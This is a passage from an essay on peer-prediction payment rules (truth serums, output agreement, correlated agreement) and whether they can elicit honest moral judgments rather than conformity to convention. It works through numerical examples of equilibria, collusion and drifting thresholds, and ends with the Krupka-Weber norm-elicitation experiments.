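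The second experiment added moral dilemmas, such as whether a country should admit refugees from Africa or send them back, and asked how appropriate each option was. Among its 355 participants, the sums differed from 100 by an average of 7.0 points for beliefs, 10.8 for moral judgments and 16.6 for desires. Moral judgments differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs. A direct test of whether they matched beliefs was inconclusive, although the data were nearly ten times more likely if moral judgments resemble beliefs than if they resemble desires.

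In the third experiment, 717 people answered questions about beliefs, desires and moral judgments on the same 21 moral dilemmas. Desires came closer to additivity than they had on non-moral questions, and they correlated with moral judgments. Cohen and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed that people tend to want what they judge right.

This is suggestive, but group averages are a weak test of how any one person judges. Suppose half the participants would rate both options at 80 and the other half would rate both at 20. Both averages would be 50, so they would sum to 100, even though each person's ratings would sum to 160 or 40. The third result, that even desires look additive on moral dilemmas, may only show that people take sides on such dilemmas, whatever attitude the question asks about. A slider for how "appropriate" an act is may also partly measure how good people think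 it is, while the theory concerns how sure they are. Cohen and colleagues nonetheless see strong evidence that moral Bayesianism describes how people actually judge, though on the philosophical dispute they say only that those who deny that moral judgments are beliefs now have more to explain.

Peer prediction does not require moral Bayesianism. Its theorems assume that people assign probabilities to what others will answer, and these are ordinary beliefs that even someone who regards her own moral view as a feeling can hold. Moral Bayesianism matters to anyone who wants to treat the collected answers as evidence about a moral fact.

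### When a view says nothing about the neighbours

The common prior matters because each person's view, or signal, has to change her forecast of other people's answers. Miller and colleagues call such a signal stochastically relevant, and they show that signals almost always are when they come from a shared state that nobody knows. The state has to be unknown because, in their model, signals are independent of each other once the state is fixed, so someone who already knows it learns nothing about her neighbour's signal from her own.

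On moral questions, people often know a good deal about the state. Suppose the small country consists of two communities of equal size. In the north, 90% of people call breaking a promise to the dead permissible, and in the south 10% do. Everyone has read these figures in a newspaper.

If the organiser pairs each person with a random compatriot, the chance that this peer says "permissible" is 50%. Northerners and southerners agree on that, whether they find the act permissible or wrong. Matching therefore pays the same on average for either answer. A scored forecast does too, because both answers now stand for the same forecast. The truth serum gives every answer a score of zero. Nobody has a financial reason to lie, tell the truth or think about the question.

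Pairing northerners with northerners doesn't restore the incentive to answer honestly. Every northerner thinks there is a 90% chance that her peer will say "permissible", whatever her own opinion. If a match pays $2, she expects $1.80 for "permissible" and $0.20 for "wrong". A northerner who finds the act wrong gives up $1.60 by saying so, while a southerner with the same opinion expects $1.80 for voicing it. The rules based on forecasts don't favour the local majority's answer in this way, but they still pay nothing extra for honesty.

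The incentive returns gradually as people become less certain of the figures. The table uses the logarithmic score and shows how much more a person expects to earn by telling the truth than by lying.

| Who the peer is and what people know | Forecast of "permissible" by someone who finds the act permissible | Forecast by someone who finds it wrong | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random compatriot, shares published | 50% | 50% | 0 |
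| Fellow northerner, share published as 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Fellow northerner, share equally likely to be 85% or 95% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 0.004 |
| Random compatriot, no poll, share equally likely to be 10% or 90% | 82% | 18% | 0.97 |

A gain of 0.004 is almost useless, because the organiser would have to pay about $1,200 per point to persuade a northern dissenter who would give up $5 to keep her view to herself. In the hotel example, $24 per point was enough. At $1,200 per point, the best and worst possible payments would be about $2,700 apart.

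Baillon proposes a betting market in which people expect to earn less as their forecasts of the group's answers get closer. They trade an asset whose value is the share of participants who answer yes. Those who answer yes may buy it at a randomly drawn price, and those who answer no may sell it. Suppose the asset pays $10 times that share. If the yes group forecasts a share of 82% and the no group forecasts 18%, each person expects to make about $2. If the forecasts are 90.3% and 87.5%, each expects to make less than half a cent. Baillon notes that once everyone knows the share, nobody can expect a profit.

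He thinks his market suits questions that people and their relatives have never asked themselves, because their own answer then tells them more about how others will answer. Questions about promises to the dead might qualify, but questions about eating meat or abortion presumably don't. He also warns about people who see themselves as fundamentally different from everyone else, perhaps because of their political views. Someone who takes her own unease about an act as a sign that others feel none would do better by lying.

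Real people may be easier to motivate than this arithmetic suggests. Baillon points to the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views. Some northern dissenters might therefore expect more people to agree with them than the newspaper reported, which would give them a reason to answer honestly, though a mistaken one.

Another possible remedy is to treat the communities separately. Miller and colleagues suggest this for raters with different tastes, such as fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies. The organiser estimates how each group tends to rate, then uses a report from one group to predict how a peer from the other will rate. This corrects for known differences between groups, but it can't make a northerner's opinion informative about people whose opinions she already knows.

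It also fails if she has private hints about her peer, such as an economist's guess at what the computer scientists on a grant panel will think of a proposal. Miller and colleagues recommend asking about each perspective separately, so that no useful hint is left out. A moral survey could likewise ask northerners for their own view and for the view they expect southerners to hold.

### Loosening the common prior

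Several later rules relax the assumptions about what people and the organiser know. They help with different parts of the problem.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) adapts the truth serum to small groups. In one of its examples with three participants, a person with a favourable impression averages −0.45 for honesty under the original truth serum and +0.30 for lying. The new version takes another participant's forecast, raises it if the person answers yes or lowers it if she answers no, and scores the result against a third participant's answer. A forecast of 34%, for instance, becomes 68% or 0%. She scores higher on average with whichever of the two is closer to what she really expects. In the same example, this part of the payment averages 0.79 for honesty and 0.66 for lying.

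This robust truth serum works for any group of three or more, and the organiser doesn't need to know anyone's starting probabilities. But it handles only yes-or-no questions, and the participants must still share a common prior, so it doesn't help with the northerners who have read the newspaper.

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) keeps the assumption that people start from the same forecast but lets them react differently to their signals. Faltings and his colleagues say they know of no setting where it is reasonable to assume that everyone with the same observation ends up with the same forecast. They require only that a person's own answer gains the most in her forecast, relative to where it started. If her view raises her forecast of "wrong" from 10% to 15%, it must not raise her forecast of any other answer by half or more. This condition fails when the share of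 people giving each answer is published, because her own view then doesn't change her forecast. Their strongest results also need the organiser to know the starting probabilities fairly closely.

They also point out that plain matching doesn't require a common prior, only that each person thinks her peer is most likely to give the same answer she does. Two people counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same time can reasonably think this. Members of the northern majority can too when their peers are northerners, but the dissenters can't reasonably expect their peers to agree with them.

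Radanovic and Faltings have also proposed a version that allows different starting points. As Baillon describes it, each person must expect her forecast to be closer to the forecasts of people who share her answer than to those of people who don't. The vegetarian in ranching country may expect 5% of people to agree with her, while the ranchers around her expect 3% and vegetarians in the city expect 30%. Her forecast is much closer to the ranchers' forecasts, so if she realises this, the condition fails for her.

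Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, go furthest by allowing people any starting beliefs. Under their basic rule, each person gives two forecasts, one before receiving her signal and one after. Suppose a woman orders a camera and puts the chance that another buyer will like it at 59%. After using it, she lowers this to 34%. The organiser infers from the drop that she was disappointed, without needing to know why she started at 59%. The organiser infers another buyer's opinion in the same way, then uses a proper scoring rule to reward both of the woman's forecasts according to how well they predicted it.

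This rule also requires a yes-or-no signal that moves the forecast in the right direction. Above all, the organiser has to reach people before they form a view. Witkowski and Parkes acknowledge that this rules out opinion polls, where people already have opinions. An adult asked about eating meat can't give a forecast from before she had a view on it.

A researcher could get around this with an unfamiliar case. She could tell people that a story concerns a broken promise, ask how many readers will find the conduct permissible, then show them the details and ask again. But readers can also use the details to predict each other's reactions. Suppose a reader first forecasts 60%. He then learns that the promise was to scatter a mother's ashes at sea and that her son threw them in a bin to save the bus fare. The reader sees nothing wrong with this, but he expects other people to be appalled, so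 he lowers his forecast to 30%. The researcher would infer from the drop that he finds the act wrong.

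## When the conventional answer is the cheapest one to agree on

Relaxing the assumption that respondents share a common prior can help make honest answering an equilibrium. But other equilibria remain, including some in which nobody's answer depends on what they think.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that practically every rule for paying people without an answer key has uninformative equilibria, in which people's reports reveal nothing about their views. If all the other participants pick their answers before reading the question, a participant's own view tells her nothing about what they will report. Her payment depends only on the reports, so the same answer pays her best whatever she thinks, and she loses nothing by picking it in advance too. These advance answers form an equilibrium if nobody would gain by changing theirs alone.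 John Nash proved that such a set of answers always exists when the numbers of people and answers are finite and people may choose between answers at random.

In the hotel example, honest guests average −0.53 under the scored forecasts of Miller and colleagues. If every guest writes "poor" regardless of her stay, each scores −0.20, so guests score higher by giving the organiser no information. If every guest writes "great", each scores only −0.78, but this is also an equilibrium because a guest who switched to "poor" on her own would score −1.71.

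Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, choose the scoring formula and slightly adjust the rule so that the honest equilibrium generally pays more than any other. Their method is for yes-or-no questions, and the organiser still has to know people's starting probabilities.

### Subtracting the agreement to expect anyway

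An organiser who asks many questions can spot blind agreement without knowing those probabilities. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, had in mind online workers who check images for objectionable content and students who grade each other's assignments. A worker can declare every image clean without looking at any of them, and if her colleagues do the same, they agree perfectly. In its simplest version, the rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh propose works like this:

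1. Two people answer one question in common, and each of them also answers a question that the other doesn't.
2. The organiser gives them one point if their answers to the common question match.
3. The organiser takes one point away if their answers to the two separate questions match.

Suppose two people answer "not wrong" to every moral question. They match on the common question and on the separate ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If they toss fair coins instead, they match half the time in both places and average 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the coins land on "not wrong" 90% of the time, they match 82% of the time in both places, and the average is still zero. Two people earn a positive amount on average only if they agree more often about the same question than about different ones.

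Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and answering honestly is an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Swapping all the labels pays the same, as with promises to the dead. They assume that the questions look alike until someone works on them, and that a person who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss.

### What everyone knows without thinking

The assumption about coin tosses suits images, since a worker who doesn't look at an image doesn't know what it shows, but it fails for moral questions. Someone who has never thought about the ethics of eating animals may still know that the people around her accept eating pigs and condemn eating dogs. If she and her peer both answer by convention, the rule rewards them, because they agree about each animal and give different answers for pigs and dogs.

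If everyone perceives the convention perfectly, and half the acts are wrong by that convention, conformers match on every common question and on half of the separate ones. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per question, the most two people can average under this rule with two possible answers. People who think for themselves will sometimes disagree, so they earn less.

In *Crowd & Prejudice*, Della Penna and Reid (2012) had already raised this problem for algorithms that judge workers by how well they agree with one another. They imagine a professor who leaves all the exam grading to teaching assistants. If the assistants expect to do well by agreeing, and each suspects that the others give higher marks for neat handwriting, each has a reason to do the same. Della Penna and Reid then compare assistants who all understand the subject and grade honestly with assistants who all follow a shared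 prejudice that happens to produce the same distribution of grades. The professor receives identical grades in both cases, so he must either trust the prejudiced assistants or distrust the honest ones.

They add that an organiser who knows what the prejudice is can identify the people who follow it. The organiser of a moral survey usually knows the convention. But someone who thinks hard about eating dogs and concludes that it is wrong gives the same answer as someone who has never thought about it, and someone who departs from the convention may have been careless rather than thoughtful.

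### A costly signal and a free one

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) turns this worry into a general result. In its model, each person can get two signals about what they are judging. The organiser wants the high-quality signal, which takes effort to get. The low-quality signal takes no effort, is the same for everyone, and may be unrelated to quality. For example, a student grading an essay can read it closely or glance at its length and formatting, and a restaurant reviewer can eat the food or look at the decor. On a moral question, the signal that takes effort would come from reflection, and the effortless one from convention.

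Their theorems cover what they call universal rules, which an organiser can run with as few as three people and without knowing how the signals are distributed. The theorems compare equilibria by Pareto dominance, where one equilibrium dominates another if nobody is worse off in it and at least one person is better off. An organiser would like every other equilibrium to be dominated by honest reports of the signal that takes effort to obtain, because people would then have a good reason to report it honestly.

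Theorem 1 states that no universal rule can guarantee this. Among the statistical patterns of signals that a given rule can get people to report honestly, either one pattern dominates another, meaning that it pays somebody more and nobody less, or none does. In the first case, there could be a society where the better-paid pattern comes from convention and the worse-paid one from reflection, and people there would do better by reporting the convention. In the second case, reporting one's reflections doesn't dominate reporting the convention.

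Theorem 2 takes effort into account and is stronger. For every universal rule, there is a situation in which following the effortless signal dominates honest reflection. The proof uses a single case, in which convention and reflection produce signals with exactly the same statistics, so reporting either one earns the same payments. Only reflection takes effort, so everyone is better off following the convention. Raising the payments doesn't help, because it raises them equally for both groups.

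Both proofs work because the organiser calculates payments from reports, and people can give identical reports whether they think the question through or follow convention. The proofs show that every universal rule fails in some case, but not how often. If reflection brought people to agree much more closely than convention does, it could pay enough more to make up for the extra effort.

Gao and colleagues also went through the universal rules they knew of, including plain matching, the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, the peer truth serum and the robust truth serum. They assumed that everyone perceives the free signal identically and that it points to each answer equally often. Under every one of these rules, reporting the free signal was an equilibrium that paid at least as much as reporting the costly one, even when effort cost nothing. (For the belief-based rules, such as the robust truth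 serum, they also assumed a symmetric scoring formula.)

The theorems don't cover Prelec's original truth serum because it needs a very large group. But when its two scores carry equal weight, the points add up to zero, so a group that reflects earns no more in total than one that gives the conventional answer, even though reflecting takes more work.

### Reflection against convention, in numbers

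Suppose an organiser applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to a long list of moral questions. Assume that each question has a correct answer, the moral state, which is "wrong" for half the questions and "not wrong" for the other half. The convention also calls half of the acts wrong. A person who reflects finds the moral state 70% of the time. A person who goes by convention reads the convention correctly 95% of the time. People make mistakes independently of each other.

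If everyone reflects, two people give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Their answers to separate questions match half the time, so each earns 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 points per question, minus the effort of thinking. If everyone follows the convention, two people match with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so each earns 0.905 − 0.50 = 0.405 points, about five times as much even before subtracting that effort.

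Suppose one person reflects while everybody else conforms, and the convention matches the moral state on 80% of questions. She and the convention are both right or both wrong 62% of the time. Because her peer occasionally misreads the convention, she matches him 60.8% of the time and earns 0.108, compared with the 0.405 she could have earned by conforming.

A single conformer among people who reflect also earns 0.108, more than the 0.08 that reflective people earn from each other, so reflection is not even an equilibrium in this case. Consulting the convention predicts what reflective people will say better than reflecting does, because the convention, read with 95% accuracy, gives the correct answer 77% of the time, while a person's own reflection gives it only 70% of the time.

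Reflection becomes an equilibrium only if the convention matches the moral state on fewer than about 72% of questions. The table compares the original case with one where the convention is right 60% of the time.

| Points per question, before the cost of thinking | Convention right on 80% of questions | Convention right on 60% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reflects | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Everyone follows the convention | 0.405 | 0.405 |
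| One person reflects, the others conform | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| One person conforms, the others reflect | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| How often a conformer is correct | 77% | 59% |
| How often a reflective person is correct | 70% | 70% |

When the convention is right 60% of the time, people who reflect are correct more often than conformers, and nobody gains by being the only one to conform. But the conformist equilibrium still pays 0.405, however often the convention is right, because conformers are compared only with each other.

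Even in the 80% case, where each person is more accurate when she conforms, conformity is bad for the organiser. If 101 people reflect and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right on practically every question. If they all follow the convention, the majority will be right only as often as the convention is, because asking more people only helps the organiser identify the convention more precisely.

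The most doubtful assumption here is that people make mistakes independently. People who reflect on eating meat have read some of the same books and grew up eating similar meals, so they probably share some errors. Shared errors would raise their pay above 0.08 by making them agree more often, but would also make the majority less reliable.

### The largest group that can coordinate

The conformers in this example don't have to plan anything with each other. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate without planning. In his best-known example, which the American Economic Association retells in a research summary, people had to meet a partner in New York City without arranging a time or place. They chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, because it stands out as the natural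 answer without any agreement. There may be no other argument for it. For example, when people try to match each other on heads or tails, most say heads.

A focal answer can stand out because it has worked before, which gives conventional moral answers an advantage. People have heard them from parents and teachers and have seen what happens to those who contradict them. A reflective answer rarely stands out in this way, since two people who think carefully about eating meat may reach different conclusions about what is acceptable.

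Hanson used Schelling's idea in his Overcoming Bias post on surprisingly popular answers, where he argued that a participant who is paid for predicting others wants to join the largest coalition able to coordinate on the same answers. Its members can agree on what to say if they can talk, and otherwise they look for a focal point. This holds even for participants who know more than the others. If a few people know from a state's detailed legal history that its rightful capital is not the city in the usual records, they still do better to name the city in the records.

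Hanson thought that if the organiser asked the question every day, it would be safe to repeat yesterday's answer. But everyone can do that, so it gives a coalition hardly any advantage. A coalition might instead change its answer daily according to a signal all its members can observe.

A coalition can gain from dishonest reports without including everyone. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many people must join before they earn more by reporting dishonestly. Its example has 100 people under a version of Miller and colleagues' rule that compares each report with all the others. With moral labels added, each person has a two-thirds chance of finding an act permissible. People who find it permissible expect 80% of the others to agree with them, and people who find it wrong expect 60% to agree.

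Han and colleagues' formula implies that 28 people who decide beforehand to say "permissible", whatever they think, can all expect to earn more than they would by being honest. A coalition that always says "wrong", the less common answer, needs 81 members to achieve this.

These figures assume that people evaluate the plan before they know their own view. A member who then finds she thinks the act is wrong might regret joining. For the plan to leave her no worse off even in that case, the coalition for "permissible" needs 45 members. Colluding workers would have to find each other and trust each other to keep to the plan. People who follow a moral convention don't have to recruit anyone, and they can be fairly sure that many others will follow it too.

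### When sincerity is easier

People may answer surveys less strategically than the argument so far implies. A person who answers once, alone and anonymously, for a small payment may find it easiest to give the answer she believes. If she expects others to do the same, sincerity is itself a focal point. Hanson accepts that in a one-off survey about state capitals, where the stakes are low and participants can't easily contact each other, the best strategy may be to think about which city really is the capital. Participants in the experiment that Lehmann describes did learn to coordinate on false reports, but they had many rounds to do so.

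How confident a person must be that others will reflect before she benefits from reflecting depends on how clear the convention is. In the case where the convention is right on 60% of questions, a person who reflects gains 0.044 points if her peer also reflects and loses 0.369 if he conforms. Even if thinking takes no effort, reflecting earns her more than conforming only if she expects at least 89% of the others to reflect. If the questions are unfamiliar and people read the convention correctly only 60% of the time instead of 95%, universal conformity earns 0.02 points per question, compared with 0.08 for universal reflection. Reflecting then earns her more as long as she expects at least one in seven of the others to reflect.

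Respondents are therefore most likely to answer sincerely on questions such as promises to the dead, where they have no settled convention to consult. Isolating them prevents them from planning their answers together, but on eating meat they still know what most people think. Isolation also does little about conventions that people have absorbed. Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, point out that even well-meaning reviewers may lean towards accepting a paper because it has a long proof. Similarly, a respondent may sincerely give the conventional answer about meat because it comes to mind first.

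People who start out sincere may also reason their way out of sincerity. This story adapts an abstract example from Waggoner and Chen. Anna and Ben each get paid if they give the same verdict on a man's conduct. There are three possible versions of what he did. He acted wrongly in version 1, which has a 40% chance of being true, and did nothing wrong in version 2 (35%) or version 3 (25%). Anna can tell whether version 1 is true, but she can't tell version 2 from version 3. Ben can tell whether version 3 is true, but he can't tell version 1 from version 2.

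Suppose version 3 is the real one, so both of them know the man did nothing wrong. Anna thinks there is a 58% chance it is version 2. If it were, Ben couldn't rule out version 1, would think it slightly more likely than version 2, and would sincerely say "wrong". So Anna says "wrong" to match him. She also says it in version 1, where it is true, which means she always says it. Once Ben works this out, he always says it too, and in version 3 they both condemn a man they know to be innocent.

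Real respondents probably don't think this many steps ahead for a small fee. The organiser can also make coordination harder. Hanson suggests asking random people at random times, keeping them in separate rooms, phrasing the questions in unusual ways, choosing participants who have personal reasons to care about the truth, and making them answer quickly. Han and colleagues imagine a website that gives workers 30 seconds to respond, so that they can't confer after seeing the task. A time limit may well protect honest answers about eating meat, but 30 seconds is too short to reach a considered judgment about it.

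## How repeated payment can move the line between permissible and wrong

In the examples so far, each person found an act either permissible or wrong. Moral impressions usually come in degrees, and they fluctuate. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a study in which people rated six dilemmas about sacrificing someone on a seven-point scale, then rated them again about a week later. On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a dilemma, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. If these people could have answered only "permissible" or "wrong", each would have had to decide where on her own scale "wrong" begins.

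In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) studied how peer-based payment affects that decision. Their example was students grading each other's essays as satisfactory or not, but the model carries over easily to moral judgments. They found that people who are paid repeatedly can gradually shift the line, and under some payment rules they can shift it so far that everyone gives the same answer to every question.

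### One scale and two labels

Suppose an organiser pays a panel every week to judge descriptions of lies. We can represent how bad each lie seems to each member with a number, where 0 is average and higher numbers are worse. This number is the sum of a shared part, which is how bad the lie seems to people in general, and a private part, which comes from the member's temperament or mood. In the simplest version of the model, both parts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

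A member calls a lie wrong if her impression of it is above some threshold, and permissible otherwise. The organiser announces a threshold of 0.1, perhaps by showing the panel a few lies that only just count as wrong. The organiser then uses output agreement, which pays members for matching a random peer's answer.

Suppose a lie strikes Clara as 0.11, just over the line. The shared and private parts vary equally, so her best guess is that half of her impression comes from the lie and half from herself. She therefore expects the lie to strike a peer as about 0.055, which is under the line. She puts the chance that it strikes her peer as above 0.1 at 48.5%, so she is more likely to match by answering "permissible". If a match pays $2, switching from "wrong" to "permissible" earns her about 6 cents more on average.

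The usual two-signal model leaves out Clara's knowledge that her impression is close to the line. If she knew only that it was above the line, the lie might be anything from slightly bad to appalling, and she would expect a peer to agree with her about two thirds of the time. Someone who knew only that her impression was below the line would expect much the same, so both would answer honestly.

Everyone whose impression lies between 0.1 and 0.2 does better by saying "permissible". Frongillo and colleagues expect the members closest to the threshold to switch first, since they have the most to gain, raising the effective threshold to, say, 0.13. A member at 0.14 then expects her peer to be at 0.07, so she switches too, and the threshold rises to 0.16. The threshold never stops rising, because a member just above a positive threshold always expects her peer to be only half as far from zero.

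The line moves faster when people adjust faster. If 10% of the panel adopts the best reply each round, and we treat the panel's average threshold as everyone's, the threshold grows by 10% per round. The panel calls 47% of lies wrong at the start, 43% after ten rounds, 32% after 20 and 11% after 30. After 40 rounds it calls fewer than one lie in 1,000 wrong, and would almost certainly permit even a lie that swindles a widow out of her savings. If the organiser had announced a threshold slightly below zero, the line would have drifted the other way, until the panel condemned even harmless lies such as insincere praise for a friend's haircut.

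Only a threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, apart from the two equilibria in which everyone always gives the same answer. A member whose impression is zero expects her peer's to be zero as well, so she expects the same payment from either label. Members above zero do better with "wrong" and members below it with "permissible", as the organiser intended. But if the threshold is 0.01, people with impressions between 0.01 and 0.02 have a reason to switch to "permissible", and the threshold begins to drift. To set it at exactly zero, the organiser would have to know exactly how the panel's impressions are distributed.

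### Stability as a test of an equilibrium

An equilibrium is stable if people's adjustments return them to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if those adjustments carry them further away. In Clara's panel, zero is unstable and the two uninformative equilibria are stable. Frongillo and colleagues argue that we should expect to see only stable equilibria in practice, since small errors are unavoidable.

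Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes tested this in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*. They simulated large populations in which some people answer honestly, others always give the same answer, and strategies spread when they earn more than average. They then checked which starting mixes end with everyone honest. Under output agreement, a population could end up giving one answer to everything even if at least half of it had started out honest. The rule of Miller and colleagues often had the same result. Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, every starting mix they considered led to honesty when there were two possible answers and people's signals were positively correlated. Rules that compare answers across questions also did better in simulations based on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses.

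These simulated people could answer honestly or ignore the question, but they couldn't slightly shift their threshold for calling something wrong. Output agreement looks worse when they can. In the simulation, honesty survived from some starting mixes of the two strategies, but with Clara's panel, any threshold other than exactly zero drifts away.

Both results depend on how people learn. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) proved in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that people won't necessarily settle on honest answers just because, over time, they do about as well as if they had stuck to the best single strategy. Under a payment rule called correlated agreement, which extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's to more than two answers, people do settle on honesty if they adjust only to their total earnings from each strategy and come to rely fully on the one that has paid best.

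### Labels that move while impressions stay put

Clara calls fewer lies "wrong" because she expects her peers to do the same. Her impression of how bad a lie is stays at 0.11. Nobody else on the panel changes her mind about that either, and nobody conspires. An organiser who plotted the weekly results would see the panel growing steadily more lenient about lying, and might well report a change in moral opinion.

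We don't know whether real panels would behave like this. The incentive is weak at first, and Clara may not be willing to call a lie permissible for 6 cents when she feels it isn't. But the incentive grows as the threshold moves, and when the threshold is at 1, a member exactly at it gains 63 cents by saying "permissible". The drift also requires repeated rounds and some way for members to learn what others answer, so a one-off survey would not produce it in this form.

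A single scale of badness is a strong assumption too. One member may care about the harm a lie does and another about the betrayal, and no single number captures both. The scale doesn't need to be continuous, though. Frongillo and colleagues found the same drift with seven grades, unless the private part of people's impressions was fairly small.

The shape of the distribution matters more. If nearly all the lies on the list are either flattery or fraud, Frongillo and colleagues' simulations suggest that a line drawn between the two can be stable even under output agreement, since hardly anyone has an impression close to it. Borderline cases are the ones at risk, and they are presumably the ones someone would consult a panel about.

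### Rules that settle on a line of their own

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule keeps the panel from drifting towards a single answer because it deducts for matches between answers to different questions. The threshold can still move. Suppose the organiser wants the panel to condemn only the worst lies and announces a threshold of 1, so that members call 24% of lies wrong. A member whose impression of a lie is exactly at the threshold thinks there is a 34% chance that her peer will call it wrong. Saying "wrong" therefore earns her 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 points on average, while "permissible" earns 0.66 − 0.76 = −0.10. She says "wrong", and so do members with somewhat milder impressions. The threshold falls until it reaches zero, where a borderline lie is no more likely to be called wrong than any other lie on the list.

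A threshold of zero is now stable and the uninformative equilibria are unstable, but the organiser who wanted a quarter of the lies condemned ends up with half of them condemned. The robust truth serum, which adjusts one participant's forecast according to another's answer, settles on the same threshold a little more slowly. The table shows the percentage of lies called wrong when the organiser announces a threshold of 1 and 10% of the panel adjusts each round.

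| Round | Output agreement | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Robust truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 3% | 37% | 35% |
| 20 | less than 0.1% | 44% | 42% |
| 40 | practically 0% | 49% | 48% |

Determinant mutual information, a rule devised by the computer scientist Yuqing Kong, also has its stable line at zero. In its simplest form, two people judge the same four lies, which the organiser splits into two pairs. A pair scores 0 if either person gives both lies the same label. Otherwise, each person has called one lie wrong and the other permissible, and the pair scores 1 if they called the same lie wrong and −1 if they called different lies wrong. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores.

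Frongillo and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium here if people have only two possible impressions, even when each person looks at all four lies before answering. This no longer holds when impressions vary in degree. Suppose the first lie strikes a member as monstrous (10), the next two as utterly harmless (−10 each) and the last as milder than average (−1). Honest answers would give the last two lies the same label, which is certain to earn her nothing. If she calls the last lie wrong, there is a fair chance that her peer does too, which would earn her a point. So she condemns a lie she finds fairly innocent because she can earn the point only by labelling the last two lies differently.

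If a few lies are far worse than the rest, the stable line shifts from the middle of the list towards them, and the panel should end up condemning somewhat less than half of the list. The line depends on the mix of lies and the payment rule, so the organiser can't change it just by announcing another one. By this logic, a panel that judged only war crimes would learn to call many of them permissible.

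People may also change where they draw the line between permissible and wrong without being paid to match anyone. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported that when unethical requests became rare, participants began to see innocuous ones as unethical. An organiser who noticed a panel's standards shifting would therefore need to compare it with a second panel, paid a flat fee to judge the same lies, before attributing the shift to the payment.

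### Collecting finer answers

The organiser could also get a different result by combining several answers, without moving the panel's line. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of passing an essay if any grader calls it satisfactory. For lies, the organiser could count one as wrong only if every member asked says it is. With the line at zero, this rule would count half of the lies as wrong with one member, a third with two, and a quarter with three, which is close to what the organiser wanted.

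Frongillo and colleagues also propose collecting finer reports and converting them into two labels afterwards. Panel members might grade each lie from 1 (harmless) to 6 (terrible), and the organiser might then count grades 5 and 6 as wrong. Correlated agreement can pay for such grades, but much depends on what counts as a match:

- If only identical grades match, people keep using the whole scale only when their private noise is low. The precision they need rises roughly with the square of the number of grades.
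- If neighbouring grades match too, a scale with four or more grades has a stable equilibrium in which people use all of them, over a much wider range of noise.

A three-point scale fails under the second version. The middle grade is next to both of the others, so it matches every grade, whether the two reports are about the same lie or different lies. Choosing it therefore earns nothing on average, so people stop using it and only two labels remain, divided at zero. Longer scales have a milder problem. People hardly use the extreme grades when their impressions are very noisy.

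A six-point scale gives the organiser five possible places to draw the line instead of one. The payment still determines how bad a lie must seem to get a 5, so the organiser can't put the line anywhere they like. More importantly, the organiser now decides which grades count as wrong. This is fine for essays, since teachers routinely set pass marks, but in ethics much of what we would want to ask people is where wrongness begins.

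*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer method that uses no labels, and so needs no threshold between them. It pays people for ranking items in the same order as a peer. A member who rates one lie 0.11 and another 0.10 would say that the first is worse, and she can expect a peer to be slightly more likely to agree than to disagree. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a person whose peers rank honestly has the best chance of earning at least any given amount by ranking honestly too. Honest ranking therefore suits cautious people as well as those who care only about their average payment.

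They assume that the items are interchangeable before anyone examines them. That might hold for a list of anonymous lies, but not for eating pigs and eating dogs, which people can rank by convention without thinking. A panel could also agree on how to rank every lie on the list without telling the organiser whether any of them is wrong.

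## What payment has done to moral answers in experiments

So far, the worry that peer-based payment rewards convention has rested mostly on theory. Some experimental economists use this tendency deliberately, paying people for matching each other's answers to moral questions in order to learn which answer is conventional.

### Paying people to name the norm

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, introduced this method. They define a social norm as a group's jointly recognised judgment about what one should or shouldn't do, which members expect each other to know. Economists have since used the method to study norms about lying, corruption, discrimination and keeping promises.

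In the original experiment, 199 people read about someone who could choose between several actions. They rated each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The instructions described appropriate actions as consistent with "moral or proper social behavior". At the end of each session, the experimenter drew one action at random and paid $5 or $10, depending on the location, to everyone who had given it the most common rating in that session. Krupka and Weber write that these payments give people incentives "not to reveal their own personal preferences".

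Krupka and Weber's rule gives dissenters less chance of being paid than output agreement, which pays raters for matching a random peer. If 10% of the people in a session give an action a certain rating, each has about a 10% chance of being paid under output agreement. Under Krupka and Weber's rule they earn nothing, because only the most common rating pays. Krupka and Weber also left out a neutral rating, since raters could have agreed on it without thinking about the norm.

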